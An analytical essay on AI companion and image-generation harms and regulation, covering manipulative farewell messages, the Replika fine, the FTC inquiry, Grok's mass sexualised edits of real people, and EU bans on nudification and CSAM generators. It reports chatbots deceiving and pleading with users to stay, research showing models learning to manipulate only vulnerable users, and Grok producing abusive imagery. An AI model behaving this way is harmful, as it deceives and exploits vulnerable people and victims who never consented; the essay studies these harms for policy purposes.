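Suppose a companion app in France sends a lonely 45-year-old man a reply from the farewell study: "I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave, I need you!" The app is on the EU market, so it easily meets the first element. De Freitas and colleagues compare such tactics to the Act's subliminal techniques, but the comparison seems weak because the user can read the sentence. The reply is easier to call deceptive, since software built to serve many customers does not exist solely for him. The company may answer that he knows the reply is fiction, or that nobody there intended to manipulate him.

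Material distortion is harder to prove. In the experiment, this reply kept people about 26 seconds longer than a neutral goodbye did. That is good evidence that it affected behaviour, but much weaker evidence that it appreciably impaired anyone's ability to decide, since many of those who carried on were explaining that they had to go. The regulator would also have to show what this particular man would have done after a different reply, and the experiment shows only an average effect across hundreds of people.

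The case would probably fail on significant harm. Twenty-six extra seconds every night add up to about two and a half hours a year. A regulator would need evidence that this man had lost sleep, savings or friends because of the app as a whole, and would have to separate the app's effect from the loneliness that drew him to it. The Act's preamble does recognise that harm can accumulate, and it does not require the company to have intended the harm. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on the bans also mention companion apps that encourage addiction-like behaviour.

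Article 5(1)(b) would not make this much easier. Its list of vulnerabilities does not include loneliness, and a company that sends the same reply to everybody can deny exploiting anyone in particular. If the user were 14, his age would count as a vulnerability, but the regulator would still have to prove distortion and significant harm.

Wongbandue's case would fit Article 5(1)(b) much better if it had happened in Europe. He had a cognitive impairment and mentioned his stroke in the chat, the invitation prompted a journey he would not otherwise have made, and he died. Meta could argue that a fatal fall is not a likely result of flirtation, but the ban covers actual harm as well as likely harm. Few cases will have a complete transcript and such a clear change in behaviour. For ordinary farewell messages, EU consumer law may be more useful, because it prohibits unfair practices that distort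 consumers' decisions, whether or not they cause significant harm.

### Italy's fine and the FTC's inquiry

Italy acted against Replika under data protection law, which does not require proof of manipulation. Garante privacy, the national data protection authority, blocked the app in February 2023 and announced a €5 million fine against its maker, Luka, in May 2025. It found that Luka had not identified a legal basis for processing users' data and had an inadequate privacy policy. Luka also had no age checks, although it claimed to exclude minors. EDPB, the board of EU data protection authorities, lists further breaches, including a failure to build data protection into the product's design.

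The Garante could prove these violations from documents and the sign-up process, without evidence that Replika had hurt anyone. But a companion app with a proper privacy policy and good age checks could still beg adults not to leave. The case was also slow, with the fine coming more than two years after the block. Even then, the Garante considered the age checks deficient, and according to its announcement, an appeal was pending. The Garante also opened a second investigation, into how Luka trained Replika's model.

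In September 2025, the US FTC opened an inquiry into companion chatbots under section 6(b), which lets it demand information for a study without accusing anyone of wrongdoing. It asked how companies test their chatbots as companions, limit harm to children and teenagers, and inform users and parents of the risks. The FTC sent orders to Google, Character.AI, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI, according to PYMNTS's *FTC Probes AI Chatbots’ Impact on Child Safety*. Of the five apps that sent manipulative farewells in the audit, only Character.AI was included.

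The inquiry had produced no public findings by June 2026, when the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, told MLex (2026) that he expected to publish a report "sometime next year". That would be faster than usual, as he said such studies usually take about five years. He wants to understand the market before bringing enforcement cases, and to rely on existing rules against deception and unfairness. A chatbot's claim to be a real person would be a fairly simple case of deception. A chatbot's plea for a user not to leave might have to be treated as unfair instead. The FTC would then have to prove substantial injury that users cannot reasonably avoid, which is much the same problem of proof that an EU regulator would face.

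The inquiry's focus on children could also leave out people like Wongbandue. Scott and Gillibrand (2026), who lead the Senate's committee on aging, wrote to Ferguson about the risks to older adults and people with disabilities. In October, Curi (2026) reported in *Scoop* that the FTC had demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic over recent safety incidents, apparently as a separate matter.

### Technical remedies

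One remedy is to stop training companions to maximise engagement. Training that rewards longer conversations will favour replies that delay a goodbye over polite ones. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (2023), Robert Irvine and colleagues at Chai described a version of this, using a model of user engagement to choose among possible replies. This lengthened conversations by up to 70% and raised retention by more than 30%. Yet two years later, Chai had the lowest share of manipulative farewells among the five apps. It may have changed its methods since, but selecting for engagement evidently does not determine how a chatbot handles a goodbye.

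A chatbot trained to win users' approval, rather than to prolong conversations, can still learn to manipulate them. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Marcus Williams and colleagues trained models on feedback from simulated users. Even when only 2% of those users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving appropriately with everyone else. Filtering out bad replies during training helped in some settings, but in others it led to subtler manipulation.

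This makes testing harder, because a test with typical users could miss the problem. The farewell audit is easy enough to repeat before every release, and an output classifier could check replies to a goodbye in the live app. But even if an app gives 200 replies without manipulation, as Flourish did, its true rate of manipulative replies could still be about 1.5%. The audit also covers only the goodbye in a short chat with a typical user. Testers should also simulate people such as a confused man who mentions a stroke and asks whether the chatbot is real.

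Break reminders are the easiest remedy to add. *US watchdog warns about ChatGPT for teens* (Pedro, 2026) lists them among the settings in ChatGPT for Teens. Evidence from online gambling suggests that they have little effect. Auer and Griffiths (2015) studied a pop-up message that appeared after 1,000 consecutive slot-machine games. Gamblers stopped playing in 0.67% of sessions after a simple version and in 1.39% after one with personalised feedback and advice. Users of companion apps may be easier to interrupt than gamblers, but a reminder will do little if the chatbot then sends pleas to stay.

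Many laws also require reminders that the user is talking to AI. Michal Luria of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Karpas that very few users are unaware of this, and that knowing it does not stop them from responding emotionally. Wongbandue was one of the few who were unaware, but his whole exchange was so short that a reminder every three hours might never have appeared. The chatbot would have helped him more by telling him the truth when he asked.

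## Grok's sexualised images of real people

Unlike Thongbue Wongbandue, who was exchanging messages with the chatbot that misled him, many of the women and children in this case had never used Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. Strangers asked Grok to undress them in photographs that were on X, the social network that xAI owns.

### From launch to restriction

Users can ask Grok's account on X in a public post to change a picture, and the account posts the result publicly. In late December 2025 Musk announced a feature that let users edit any image on X with one click. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026) dates the surge in use to 29 December. Two days later Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini, and demand rose sharply. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger,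 Freedman and Thompson, 2026), a New York Times investigation, reports that Grok posted 311,762 images in the nine days before Musk's post and more than 4.4 million in the nine days after.

*Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (Fatimah, 2026) reports that by 3 January the Grok account had posted "we've identified lapses in safeguards". The chatbot may have generated that sentence, so it is weak evidence of what the company knew. On 9 January (8 January according to the Times), X limited image editing to paying users. Futurism points out that this did not stop subscribers from undressing people in images.

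X imposed the more serious restriction on 14 January, when it stopped Grok's account from producing images of real people in revealing clothing. Grok then largely stopped fulfilling requests to show people in bikinis, though it still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. The restriction did not cover Grok's separate app or website, where users could still make sexual images in private.

Later tests suggest that the problem shrank but persisted. *X's Grok chatbot is still generating fake nude images* (Hutchinson, 2026) describes research from June in which users could still make fake nudes. In September, the Canadian Centre for Child Protection found that Grok was still generating banned content, according to *X continues to host CSAM content* (Hutchinson, 2026).

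### The safeguards missing at launch

Nobody outside xAI knows exactly which filters it was running in December, and some may have existed and failed. But the results show that several ordinary safeguards were either absent or ineffective.

The first is consent. The feature let anyone edit a stranger's photograph without that person's permission. Limiting it to the user's own uploads would have removed the one-click route from a woman's post to a sexualised copy of her photograph, though people could still have uploaded a stranger's picture.

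An input classifier should have caught many of the requests, because users often asked openly for what they wanted and filters for plain requests are among the easier ones to build. *Grok'd*, by the British research group CIR, analyses 1,625 requests for abusive images. Of these, 72% concerned images of women, and 98% of those were sexualised.

An output classifier could have caught much of the rest before Grok posted it. The Times's reporters sorted half a million of the images with two AI models, one to find women and the other to judge whether the picture was sexual. xAI could have run a similar check on every image, and it also had the original photograph and the user's request, which the reporters lacked. A stricter rule for anyone who might be a child would also have been sensible, because software often misjudges teenagers' ages.

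False alarms also do less harm in image editing than in a chat about suicide. If the filter wrongly refuses to edit a woman's own beach photograph, she only goes without the edited picture. xAI could therefore have set a low threshold for refusing requests and accepted many wrong refusals.

Automatic publication made each failure worse. Most nudification tools, which turn a photo of a clothed person into a nude or sexual one, give the result only to the user. Grok posted it publicly, often in a reply beneath the woman's own photograph, before anyone could review it. Anyone monitoring the daily totals would have noticed a fourteenfold rise, but there may have been few people to do so. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) reports that, according to internal documents obtained by the Washington Post, Grok's safety team had two or three members for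 most of 2025.

X imposed a partial fix 16 days after the surge began. The same fix was probably technically possible before the launch.

### How many images

The Center for Countering Digital Hate took a random sample of 20,000 images from the roughly 4.6 million that Grok posted on X between 29 December and 8 January. Its software classed 12,995 of them, or 65%, as sexualised. At that rate, Grok posted about 3 million sexualised images, or 190 a minute. The group also found 101 sexualised images in the sample of people who appeared to be children, which suggests a total of about 23,000.

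The number of images of children in a random sample depends partly on chance. The count of a rare event typically varies by about its square root, here about 10, and a 95% interval is roughly twice that in each direction. Another sample of 20,000 could plausibly have contained anywhere from 81 to 121 such images. Since each sampled image represents about 230 on X, the interval for the total is about 19,000 to 28,000. The figure of 3 million is based on a much larger count, so its sampling interval is only about 30,000 either way.

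These intervals are valid only if every image in the sample was sorted correctly. The Center reports an F1 score of 95% for its software, which combines the share of flagged images that are sexualised with the share of sexualised images that the software flags. Software with that score might flag nothing wrongly but miss nearly 10% of the sexualised images, in which case the true total would be about 3.3 million. Or it might find them all but be wrong in nearly 10% of its flags, in which case the total would be about 2.7 million. Classifier error could shift the estimate by ten times as much as sampling error.

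People checked the images that the software flagged as showing children and kept only those that showed someone clearly under 18. This removes most false alarms but cannot recover images the software missed. If it missed one in five, the true total would be about 29,000, just above the sampling interval. The check probably also excluded some older teenagers who could pass for adults.

Whatever the sample size, the results depend on what counts as sexualised. The Center's definition includes any photorealistic person in underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothing, as well as sexual poses and fluids, so it covers both ordinary holiday pictures and images meant to humiliate someone. The researchers did not have the requests or the original photographs, so they could not tell how many subjects had consented, how many pictures were already sexual before Grok edited them, or how many showed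 no real person.

For the same reason, not all of the 23,000 images are child sexual abuse material in the legal sense. Vergnolle's claim that Grok generated at least 23,000 such images is stronger than the sample supports.

The Times counted more narrowly and arrived at 1.8 million.

| | Center for Countering Digital Hate | Conger and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Period | 29 December to 8 January | 31 December to 8 January |
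| Images Grok posted | About 4.6 million | More than 4.4 million |
| Images analysed | Random sample of 20,000 | 525,000 from 1 to 7 January |
| What counted | Sexualised images of women, men or children | Sexualised images of women |
| Share | 65% | At least 41% |
| Estimated total | About 3 million | At least 1.8 million |

The periods and totals are so similar that most of the gap must come from what each group counted and the threshold its software used. The Times called its estimate conservative. That estimate is of the same order of magnitude as the Center's, which is useful corroboration because the Center is a campaign group with a history of conflict with Musk. He sued it in 2023 over an earlier study of X. A court dismissed the suit, and an appeal was pending in January.

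Both estimates exclude images that people made privately on Grok's app and website. Outsiders could count the images on X within weeks because they were public, but nobody outside the company can measure how many were made privately. People could still make them privately after the restrictions of 14 January.

### Why a 48-hour removal duty comes too late

The main US federal law on such images is the Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025. The Act makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of an identifiable person without consent, including realistic computer-generated ones. To get an image removed, the person depicted, or someone acting for them, can send the platform a signed notice that identifies the image and states that the person did not consent to it. The platform then has 48 hours to take it down and must make reasonable efforts to remove identical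 copies. The Federal Trade Commission enforces this removal duty.

The removal duty did not yet bind X in January, because platforms had until 19 May 2026 to set up the procedure. Many of the pictures would have fallen outside it anyway. The Act covers nudity, sexual acts and sexual fluids, so a woman whom Grok had put in an opaque bikini would generally have had no claim. English law on sharing intimate images is somewhat broader and includes breasts or buttocks covered only by underwear.

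For images that the Act does cover, the 48-hour removal period starts only when the platform receives a valid notice. By then the woman has had to find the image, and strangers have had time to see and save it. At the pace the Center estimated, Grok would have posted about 547,000 more sexualised images during those 48 hours. Removing one image also does not prevent another edit of the same photograph, which needs its own notice because it is not an identical copy.

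In a follow-up, the Center found that 29% of the sexualised images of children in its sample were still accessible on X on 15 January, a week after the sampled period ended, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. Even when a post was gone, anyone with the image's direct address could still open the file.

A removal duty is still worth having because the victim does not need to find out who made the image or prove that the platform was careless, and because it covers images made with any tool. The short deadline creates a risk that platforms will remove lawful images, since they face penalties for leaving an unlawful image up but not for removing a lawful one in good faith. A politician could exploit this to get a satirical picture taken down. The duty also only removes existing images, while Grok's problem was that it kept generating new ones, which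 only safeguards at the point of generation could have reduced.

### X's replies and the American cases

X has mostly blamed its users. In early January it said it removes illegal content and suspends accounts, TechSpot reports. It also said that people who use Grok to make such content will "suffer the same consequences as if they upload illegal content". In mid-January X added that it did not tolerate child sexual exploitation, non-consensual nudity or unwanted sexual material, according to Conger and colleagues. X and xAI did not answer the Times's request for comment on the estimates.

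Users who asked for these images share the blame, but xAI's own model made them and its own account posted them. A company that only hosts uploads has no such chance to stop a picture from being made. xAI's role also weakens a defence under Section 230, although the company can reply, in line with Jess Miers's argument, that the user supplied both the photograph and the idea.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation on 14 January and sent xAI a cease-and-desist letter two days later. Private suits began the same week, when the writer Ashley St. Clair, who has a child with Musk, sued xAI in New York over sexualised images of her. Plaintiffs in another suit claim that xAI failed to adopt "industry-standard guardrails". That phrase could matter in a design-defect case because it invites comparison with competitors' practices.

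In September a survivor of child sexual abuse alleged that Grok had used photographs of her to generate new illegal images (Robins-Early, 2026, *Child sexual abuse survivor alleges Elon Musk’s AI chatbot used photos*). Her suit also raises the question of what xAI trained its model on. Musk denied knowing that Grok had ever produced "any naked underage images". His denial is narrower than the Center's findings, because the Center counts images of children in bikinis as sexualised.

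Apple and Google could have acted faster than any court. Their app-store policies prohibit apps that make sexualised images of real people, and the companies had removed similar apps from other developers. Yet Grok was still in both stores when the estimates appeared on 22 January, despite an open letter from 28 advocacy groups.

### National blocks and Ofcom's investigation

Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January and Malaysia did so on 11 January. Both restored access after the company promised changes. A national block also stops people from using the chatbot for harmless purposes such as homework, but these two took effect within days, when European regulators were only starting their inquiries.

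Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator, contacted X on 5 January and gave it until 9 January to explain itself, according to RTTNews. X answered on time, and Ofcom opened a formal investigation on 12 January. The two rounds of restrictions on Grok nearly coincided with Ofcom's deadline and the start of its investigation. Regulatory pressure may well have prompted the restrictions, but the blocks and the public anger came in the same fortnight, so nobody can separate the effects of the three.

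Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) sets out X's duties to assess the risk of illegal content on its service, take proportionate measures to keep users from encountering it, and remove it swiftly once X is aware of it. Illegal content includes intimate image abuse and child sexual abuse material. Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In the most serious cases, it can ask a court to block the service. Officials warned in January that a block would have to clear a "high bar", according to *Grok ban remains on table, but UK regulator warns of ‘high bar’* (Figueiredo, 2026).

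Progress since then has been slow. According to a timeline by Digital Policy Alert, Ofcom concluded on 3 February that xAI itself was outside its jurisdiction for this investigation, and later that month it announced a behavioural audit. Its researchers would test X and Grok from accounts Ofcom controlled.

In October Ofcom narrowed the case to illegal content and the handling of complaints. It had found that some accounts without age verification could see pornography on X, but this fault was unrelated to Grok and X fixed it when Ofcom raised it. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) describes the investigation as entering a new phase, in which Ofcom would decide whether X had met its duties. Ofcom described its position more cautiously, saying it was still gathering evidence and examining whether it had reasonable grounds to find a breach.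 If it finds such grounds, it must issue a provisional notice and let X respond before making a final decision. Nearly eleven months after opening the case, it had not announced one. The article also cites a Reuters report that Grok was still making sexualised images even when users stated that the subjects had not consented.

Other platforms face the same duties. In September Ofcom (2026) warned technology companies that they had only weeks left to introduce measures against the spread of illegal intimate images and deepfakes.

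### The European Commission's case

The European Commission opened its own investigation on 26 January under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms. The largest platforms must assess the "systemic" risks their services create, such as the spread of illegal content or gender-based violence, and take measures to reduce them. They must also assess any feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks before deploying it. According to the European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026), the investigation covers whether X assessed Grok and sent the Commission a report before deployment.

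The Commission would next issue preliminary findings, which X could contest, and then a decision, which could include a fine of up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover. On 3 December 2026 it issued preliminary findings against Meta over scam advertisements, as part of proceedings it had opened in April 2024. At that pace, preliminary findings on Grok would arrive in the autumn of 2028.

In late 2025, after a two-year investigation, the Commission fined X €120 million over its blue check marks, which it considered deceptive. Cook and Chan (2026) report in *EU vows to defend its stand against X* that X is asking the EU's General Court to annul the fine, and that the US Justice Department applied in September 2026 to support X's case. The department accuses the Commission of regulatory overreach. A fine over Grok would probably meet the same opposition, although American officials would find it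 harder to present sexualised images of children as a free-speech issue.

### Whether Europe needed new law

Vergnolle questions whether adding new provisions, such as the EU's ban on nudification tools that took effect in December 2026, is better than vigorously enforcing existing ones. None of the three annual risk reports X had produced under the DSA assessed Grok, although X had built the chatbot into its service. In one report, X rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item".

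This argument is persuasive for images posted on X. The law already required the company to look for the danger in advance, and anyone who reads its risk reports can see that they left out Grok. The Commission could have challenged that omission before one-click editing existed. It has since fined the shopping platform Temu €200 million over a risk report that relied on general information about online retail instead of examining Temu's own service (Sarah K, 2026, *What the first half of 2026 tells us about DSA enforcement*). Leaving Grok out altogether looks at least as serious.

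The argument is weaker for the separate app and website. Vergnolle classes every variant of Grok as either part of X's service or a related system that X should have assessed. That seems right for the edit button on X but more doubtful for an app that someone uses without an X account. The gap is already clear in the UK, where Ofcom cannot pursue xAI in this case. Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns* reports Ofcom's warning that current law restricts action against standalone chatbots. Better enforcement against X would not have covered an image made privately on the app and sent round a school by text message.

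A platform can comply with a duty to assess risk and still host some abusive images, provided that its measures were reasonable. A ban on the tool removes that defence, but authorities still have to enforce the ban against the same companies and under the same pressure from Washington.

The Commission could have decided earlier whether X met any duty to file a risk report on Grok before the feature went live. It already knows whether it received a report, whereas judging whether X's safeguards were adequate requires a great deal of evidence. X might dispute that the feature needed a report, but that is a narrow legal question. An early decision would have clarified what every other platform must file before launching an image tool.

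## Keeping abuse material out of image generators

Since 2 December 2026, EU law has also applied to image generators themselves, whether or not users post the images on a platform such as X. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) adds two bans to Article 5 of the AI Act, alongside those on manipulation and exploitation. One covers intimate images of real people who have not consented, and the other child sexual abuse material (CSAM). A company can still sell a general image generator in the EU if it builds in adequate safeguards. The effect of the bans therefore depends on what safeguards can do and whether anyone can lawfully test them.

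### What the law prohibits

| | Intimate images, Article 5(1)(ba) | CSAM, Article 5(1)(bb) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Material | Realistic images, video, audio or similar material showing a person's intimate parts or sexually explicit activity | Whatever a 2011 EU directive defines as child pornography or a pornographic performance |
| Does the person have to exist? | Yes, and be identifiable | No |
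| Does consent make it lawful? | Yes, if it is explicit, informed, freely given and specific | No |
| Main exceptions | Edits that neither expose more of the body nor change the sexual activity; some medical uses | Cases in which national law recognises a "without right" defence, such as police work |

Under both bans, a provider may not offer a system whose purpose is to make the prohibited material. It also may not offer a system with another purpose if such material is "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" without significant technical modification, and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. A holiday-photo editor that undresses people whenever a user asks would break the law, but one that did so once, in a way nobody could repeat, probably would not.

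A nudification tool can stay legal in principle if the people depicted consent. Under the regulation's preamble, the tool should have a reliable way to collect and demonstrate that consent. A checkbox where the user promises that the depicted person agreed is unlikely to be enough, because that person never sees it. The preamble also excludes pictures that leave the intimate parts covered, so the ban would not apply to many of the bikini images that Grok made.

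The AI Act's ban on use applies only to deployers who intend to make prohibited material, and a person who uses AI for private, non-professional purposes is not a deployer. If a 15-year-old boy uses an app to turn a classmate's photograph into a fake nude image, the Act applies to the company behind the app, while the boy's conduct is left to criminal law.

The law is less clear about how good the safeguards must be. The article requires them to "reliably prevent" the prohibited output. Under the preamble, they are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent such output or "sufficiently reduce" its likelihood. No known safeguard works every time, so only the preamble's standard seems workable, but it doesn't specify how much reduction is sufficient. The Commission published draft guidelines on the day the bans began and is taking comments until 8 January 2027, so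 companies have to comply before they can read the final version.

### Fines and enforcers

The usual Article 5 fines apply, so a large company risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). For small and medium-sized companies, the AI Act uses the lower figure, so a nudification site with a turnover of €2 million would risk at most €140,000. An order to withdraw the product could matter more to such a business than the fine.

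The Commission's AI Office has sole authority over an app if the same company, or group of companies, makes both the app and the general-purpose model behind it. It also supervises AI that is part of a very large online platform. Grok qualifies on both grounds, and its standalone app qualifies on the first, so the AI Office should not face the gap that limits Ofcom in Britain. It can order a company to give it access to a system and can inspect the company's premises.

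National authorities handle most other systems, including a typical nudification site that runs on somebody else's model. The operators of such sites are often the hardest to find, and some of the authorities are barely set up. Germany's network regulator has received more than 40 new positions for its AI work, according to *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will* (Köver, 2026). Ireland's AI Office was five months old when the bans began. Austria had not yet named an authority, the country's Green party complained in a press release (Grüne, 2026).

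The European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification’ apps starts to apply* adds that people can complain to the authorities or go directly to court. On the same day, the Commission used the Digital Services Act to request information from Google Play, the Apple App Store, Google Search and Meta. It asked whether they had assessed the risk of spreading nudification apps and what they were doing to stop users, including minors, from downloading illegal ones. The Commission did not accuse anyone of a breach in these requests. But there are only two big app stores, and both are easy to find and have a lot to lose, so pressure on them may work faster than tracking down each app's owner.

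### Cleaning the training data

The preamble lists measures a provider could take, beginning with data cleaning. Image generators are trained on huge collections of captioned pictures, mostly from the public web, and some of those collections have contained abuse material.

In December 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported finding links to child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B, one of the largest public image datasets. LAION, a German nonprofit, had published about 5.85 billion web links with captions, and developers used the links to download the images. Thiel could not lawfully view the suspected images, so he used software to pick out likely links and sent them to services that compare images with known abuse material. Child-protection specialists helped confirm the results. He found 3,226 suspected entries, of which outside organisations confirmed 1,008.

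That is about one suspected entry in 1.8 million, so nobody would have noticed the problem by browsing. The count was probably too low, because many links had already stopped working and the comparison mainly recognised images that had already been catalogued.

LAION withdrew the collection at once. In August 2024 it published a cleaned version, without 2,236 links that matched lists from Stanford and from British and Canadian child-protection organisations. This could not change models already trained on the old version, such as Stable Diffusion 1.5, a popular image generator. That same month, the company Runway removed the model from its page on Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, but people who had downloaded it still had their copies.

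### Matching known images

LAION's partners relied largely on hash matching, which compares digital fingerprints. An ordinary fingerprint changes completely if a single pixel changes, so it would miss a copy that a website had resized. Software that detects abuse material uses perceptual hashes, which stay nearly the same when the picture looks nearly the same. It counts the differences between two fingerprints and treats the pictures as a match if there are few. A looser threshold finds more copies but also matches more innocent pictures, which can lead to false reports like Amazon's.

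The big advantage of hash matching is that a developer needs only a list of the illegal pictures' digital fingerprints, or hashes, and never has to hold the pictures themselves. The same list can screen photographs that users upload for editing. But the software can find copies of a newly generated picture only after an analyst has identified it and added its hash to the list.

Online services also need legal permission to scan people's communications. INHOPE's *AI-Generated CSAM* (2026), a guide from an international association of hotlines, says the EU has reinstated its temporary rules allowing services to detect and report CSAM voluntarily. The rules run until 3 April 2028, and negotiations on a permanent law continue.

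### Separating sexual content from images of children

Removing every illegal image from the training data would not be enough, because models can combine concepts they learned separately. A model trained on pictures of astronauts and pictures of horses can draw an astronaut on a horse, even if no training picture showed one. Similarly, a model trained on lawful adult pornography and ordinary pictures of children may be able to produce abuse material even if its training data contained none. Thiel thought this ability could matter more than the relatively few illegal images in LAION-5B, although he expected those to have some influence too.

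Thorn and All Tech Is Human, two American nonprofits, recommended in *Safety by Design for Generative AI* (2024) that developers keep depictions of children separate from adult sexual content in training data. Developers can exclude the sexual content when training a general-purpose tool, or the depictions of children when training a tool for adult material.

Either choice makes the model worse at something lawful. In 2022, Stability AI filtered explicit pictures out of the training data for Stable Diffusion 2.0. The filter also removed many harmless photographs, and some users complained that the model drew people badly. The company loosened the filter in the next version a few weeks later.

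Filters also miss many images at this scale. If a collection contained 100 million sexual images and software found 99% of them, a million would remain. Separating images by age is harder still, because face software mistakes many 17-year-olds for adults, as NIST's tests show. Separation also doesn't help much if somebody later trains the model on more images.

### Checking requests, pictures and accounts

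The remaining safeguards work while people use the tool. A prompt classifier checks each request. It can miss an ambiguous request, and it may refuse a children's author who wants a drawing of a girl in a bath.

An output classifier, which checks the finished picture, can catch some of what the prompt classifier misses, but it has to classify both whether the picture is sexual and whether the person in it is a child. Developers also have trouble building one because they cannot simply collect illegal pictures to train it on.

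Using both classifiers helps a great deal if they make different mistakes. Suppose each misses 5% of abusive requests. If their errors were independent, both would miss 0.25%, or 2,500 out of a million. In practice, cases such as a subject who could be 17 or 20 are often difficult for both, so the real figure would be higher.

When a classifier catches something, the provider can close the account and report the user. This can stop an offender from coming back, but it doesn't prevent anything the classifiers missed. Another rule whose grace period ended on 2 December may help investigators a little. According to Jarovsky, generative AI systems that were on the EU market before August 2026 must now mark their output as AI-generated in a machine-readable form. The mark could save police from searching for a child who does not exist, but only if the picture came from a company that follows the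 rule.

### Testing a model without committing a crime

The EU's standard requires safeguards that work "demonstrably". Companies normally show this by red-teaming, in which testers try to get a system to produce prohibited output and the developer fixes the weaknesses they find. With child sexual abuse material, a test that gets past the safeguards produces an illegal image. In the UK, making such an image has been a crime even when the only purpose was to check a safeguard.

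Developers can partly test their safeguards without producing anything illegal. They can run written requests through a prompt classifier while the image model is switched off. A hotline or police unit that is legally allowed to hold abuse material can run a company's output classifier on that material and report the error rate to the company. Neither method shows how the whole system would respond to a determined user.

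In November 2025, the British government proposed an amendment to its Crime and Policing Bill that lets ministers authorise AI developers and child-protection organisations to test whether models can generate abuse material, without committing an offence. The NSPCC, a British children's charity, welcomed the idea but objected that companies could choose whether to take part.

The EU has no such list of testers. Its ban on CSAM tools does not apply where national law recognises a person's reason for acting as legitimate, which lawyers call a "without right" defence. The regulation's preamble includes red-teaming and evaluation as examples of legitimate use, provided the purpose is to check compliance with the ban.

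| | United Kingdom | European Union |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who may test | Developers and organisations that ministers designate | Anyone whom the relevant national law protects |
| When the tester knows | Before the test | Possibly only after a prosecutor or court has considered it |
| Same rule everywhere? | One national scheme | Up to 27 national laws |
| Main weakness | Ministers may leave out small research groups | Cautious companies may not test at all |

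The British approach seems better for a company's lawyers, who will want written permission before anyone makes such a picture. The EU's wording might protect an academic whom ministers would not think to designate, but only in a country whose criminal law already has a suitable defence. INHOPE reports that the EU institutions agreed in June 2026 to revise the 2011 directive to address AI systems designed or adapted to produce CSAM. The revision still needs formal adoption, and then each country has to write it into national law.

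Even lawful testing cannot prove that a model is safe. If testers tried 10,000 times to generate illegal images and failed every time, the true success rate could still be about 0.03%. At that rate, a million attempts by users would produce about 300 illegal images. A regulator will have to decide whether reducing the risk to that level is sufficient.

### Models that anyone can download

Most of these safeguards require the provider to keep control of the model. With an open-weight model, the developer publishes the weights, the numbers the model learned in training, and anyone can run it on their own computer. The developer cannot see requests, so it has nothing to report, and it has no accounts to close. It also cannot recall the copies, as the history of Stable Diffusion 1.5 shows. The only protections that remain are those within the weights, such as the effects of cleaner training data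 and a learned tendency to refuse, and further training can weaken them.

Under the EU's rules, a developer is responsible for output that its model produces without significant technical modification. It must also correct misuse it observes or hears about, as far as is reasonable given how it released the model. According to Köver, if someone deliberately alters an open model, for example by removing its safeguards, the altered version counts as a new system and that person is liable for it.

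AlgorithmWatch, a German advocacy group, had warned legislators against making open-source developers liable for every conceivable misuse by strangers. It argued that this would cripple independent research and leave the market to the few corporations that already dominate it. *Targeted and Ignored* (Shultz, Heumann and colleagues, 2026), a policy brief from the think tank Agora Digitale Transformation, calls for the ban to cover the misuse of open-weight models as well.

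Liability depends largely on what "significant" means. If adding someone else's small file to a model counts as a significant modification, the developers of most open models will rarely be liable, and the duty will fall on hobbyists whom regulators may never identify. If it doesn't count, developers will be responsible for files they didn't write. For models released from now on, I would place more of the responsibility on developers, since they can still clean and separate the training data before release.

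Rules are easier to enforce against websites that host models than against the people who alter the models. Hugging Face already forbids non-consensual sexual imagery, but The Next Web reports that only 3% of the Spaces that the research group AI Forensics audited moderated their own output. Spaces are small applications that users publish on Hugging Face. The Next Web argues that bans aimed at consumer apps don't address hosting, because a model stays online after an app built on it disappears. This criticism only partly applies to the EU ban, which covers any AI system placed on the market, not just consumer apps. But the ban may be hard to enforce when the provider is an anonymous account.

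Britain relies more on criminal law. Adapting a model to make CSAM or distributing such a model is an offence there, and building one can bring up to five years in prison, according to InternetUA's *Кількість створених ШІ зображень із насильством над дітьми* (2026). The Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026) gives police guidance on further offences that cover nudification tools. A fine based on company turnover would have little effect on a man with an altered model on his laptop. Criminal law can reach him, but only if the police find him.

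### What the Internet Watch Foundation has counted

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) is a British charity that looks for abuse material online and works to have it taken down. *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) reports that IWF analysts identified 6,310 AI-generated images in the first half of 2026, compared with 4,512 in all of 2025. The 40% figure understates the increase because it compares six months with twelve, and the monthly average was about 2.8 times as high.

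Girls appeared in 98% of the images for which analysts had recorded age and sex. Most of the children appeared to be between 7 and 13, InternetUA reports, and the Internet Watch Foundation's *IWF urges EU action as more AI child sexual abuse images found* mentions some under two. The new figures cover only still images. The charity has also reported that videos rose from 13 in 2024 to 3,440 in 2025.

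These numbers are much smaller than NCMEC's, but they count images that the charity assessed as illegal, whereas most of NCMEC's AI-related reports in 2025 came from Amazon's automated scans. The charity's figures are not an estimate of how much material exists. The total could rise because offenders made more, or because analysts searched harder or found one large collection. It could also be too low, since the most realistic images may pass for photographs. The figures also do not show which tools offenders used, so a fall next year would not prove that the EU's ban had worked.

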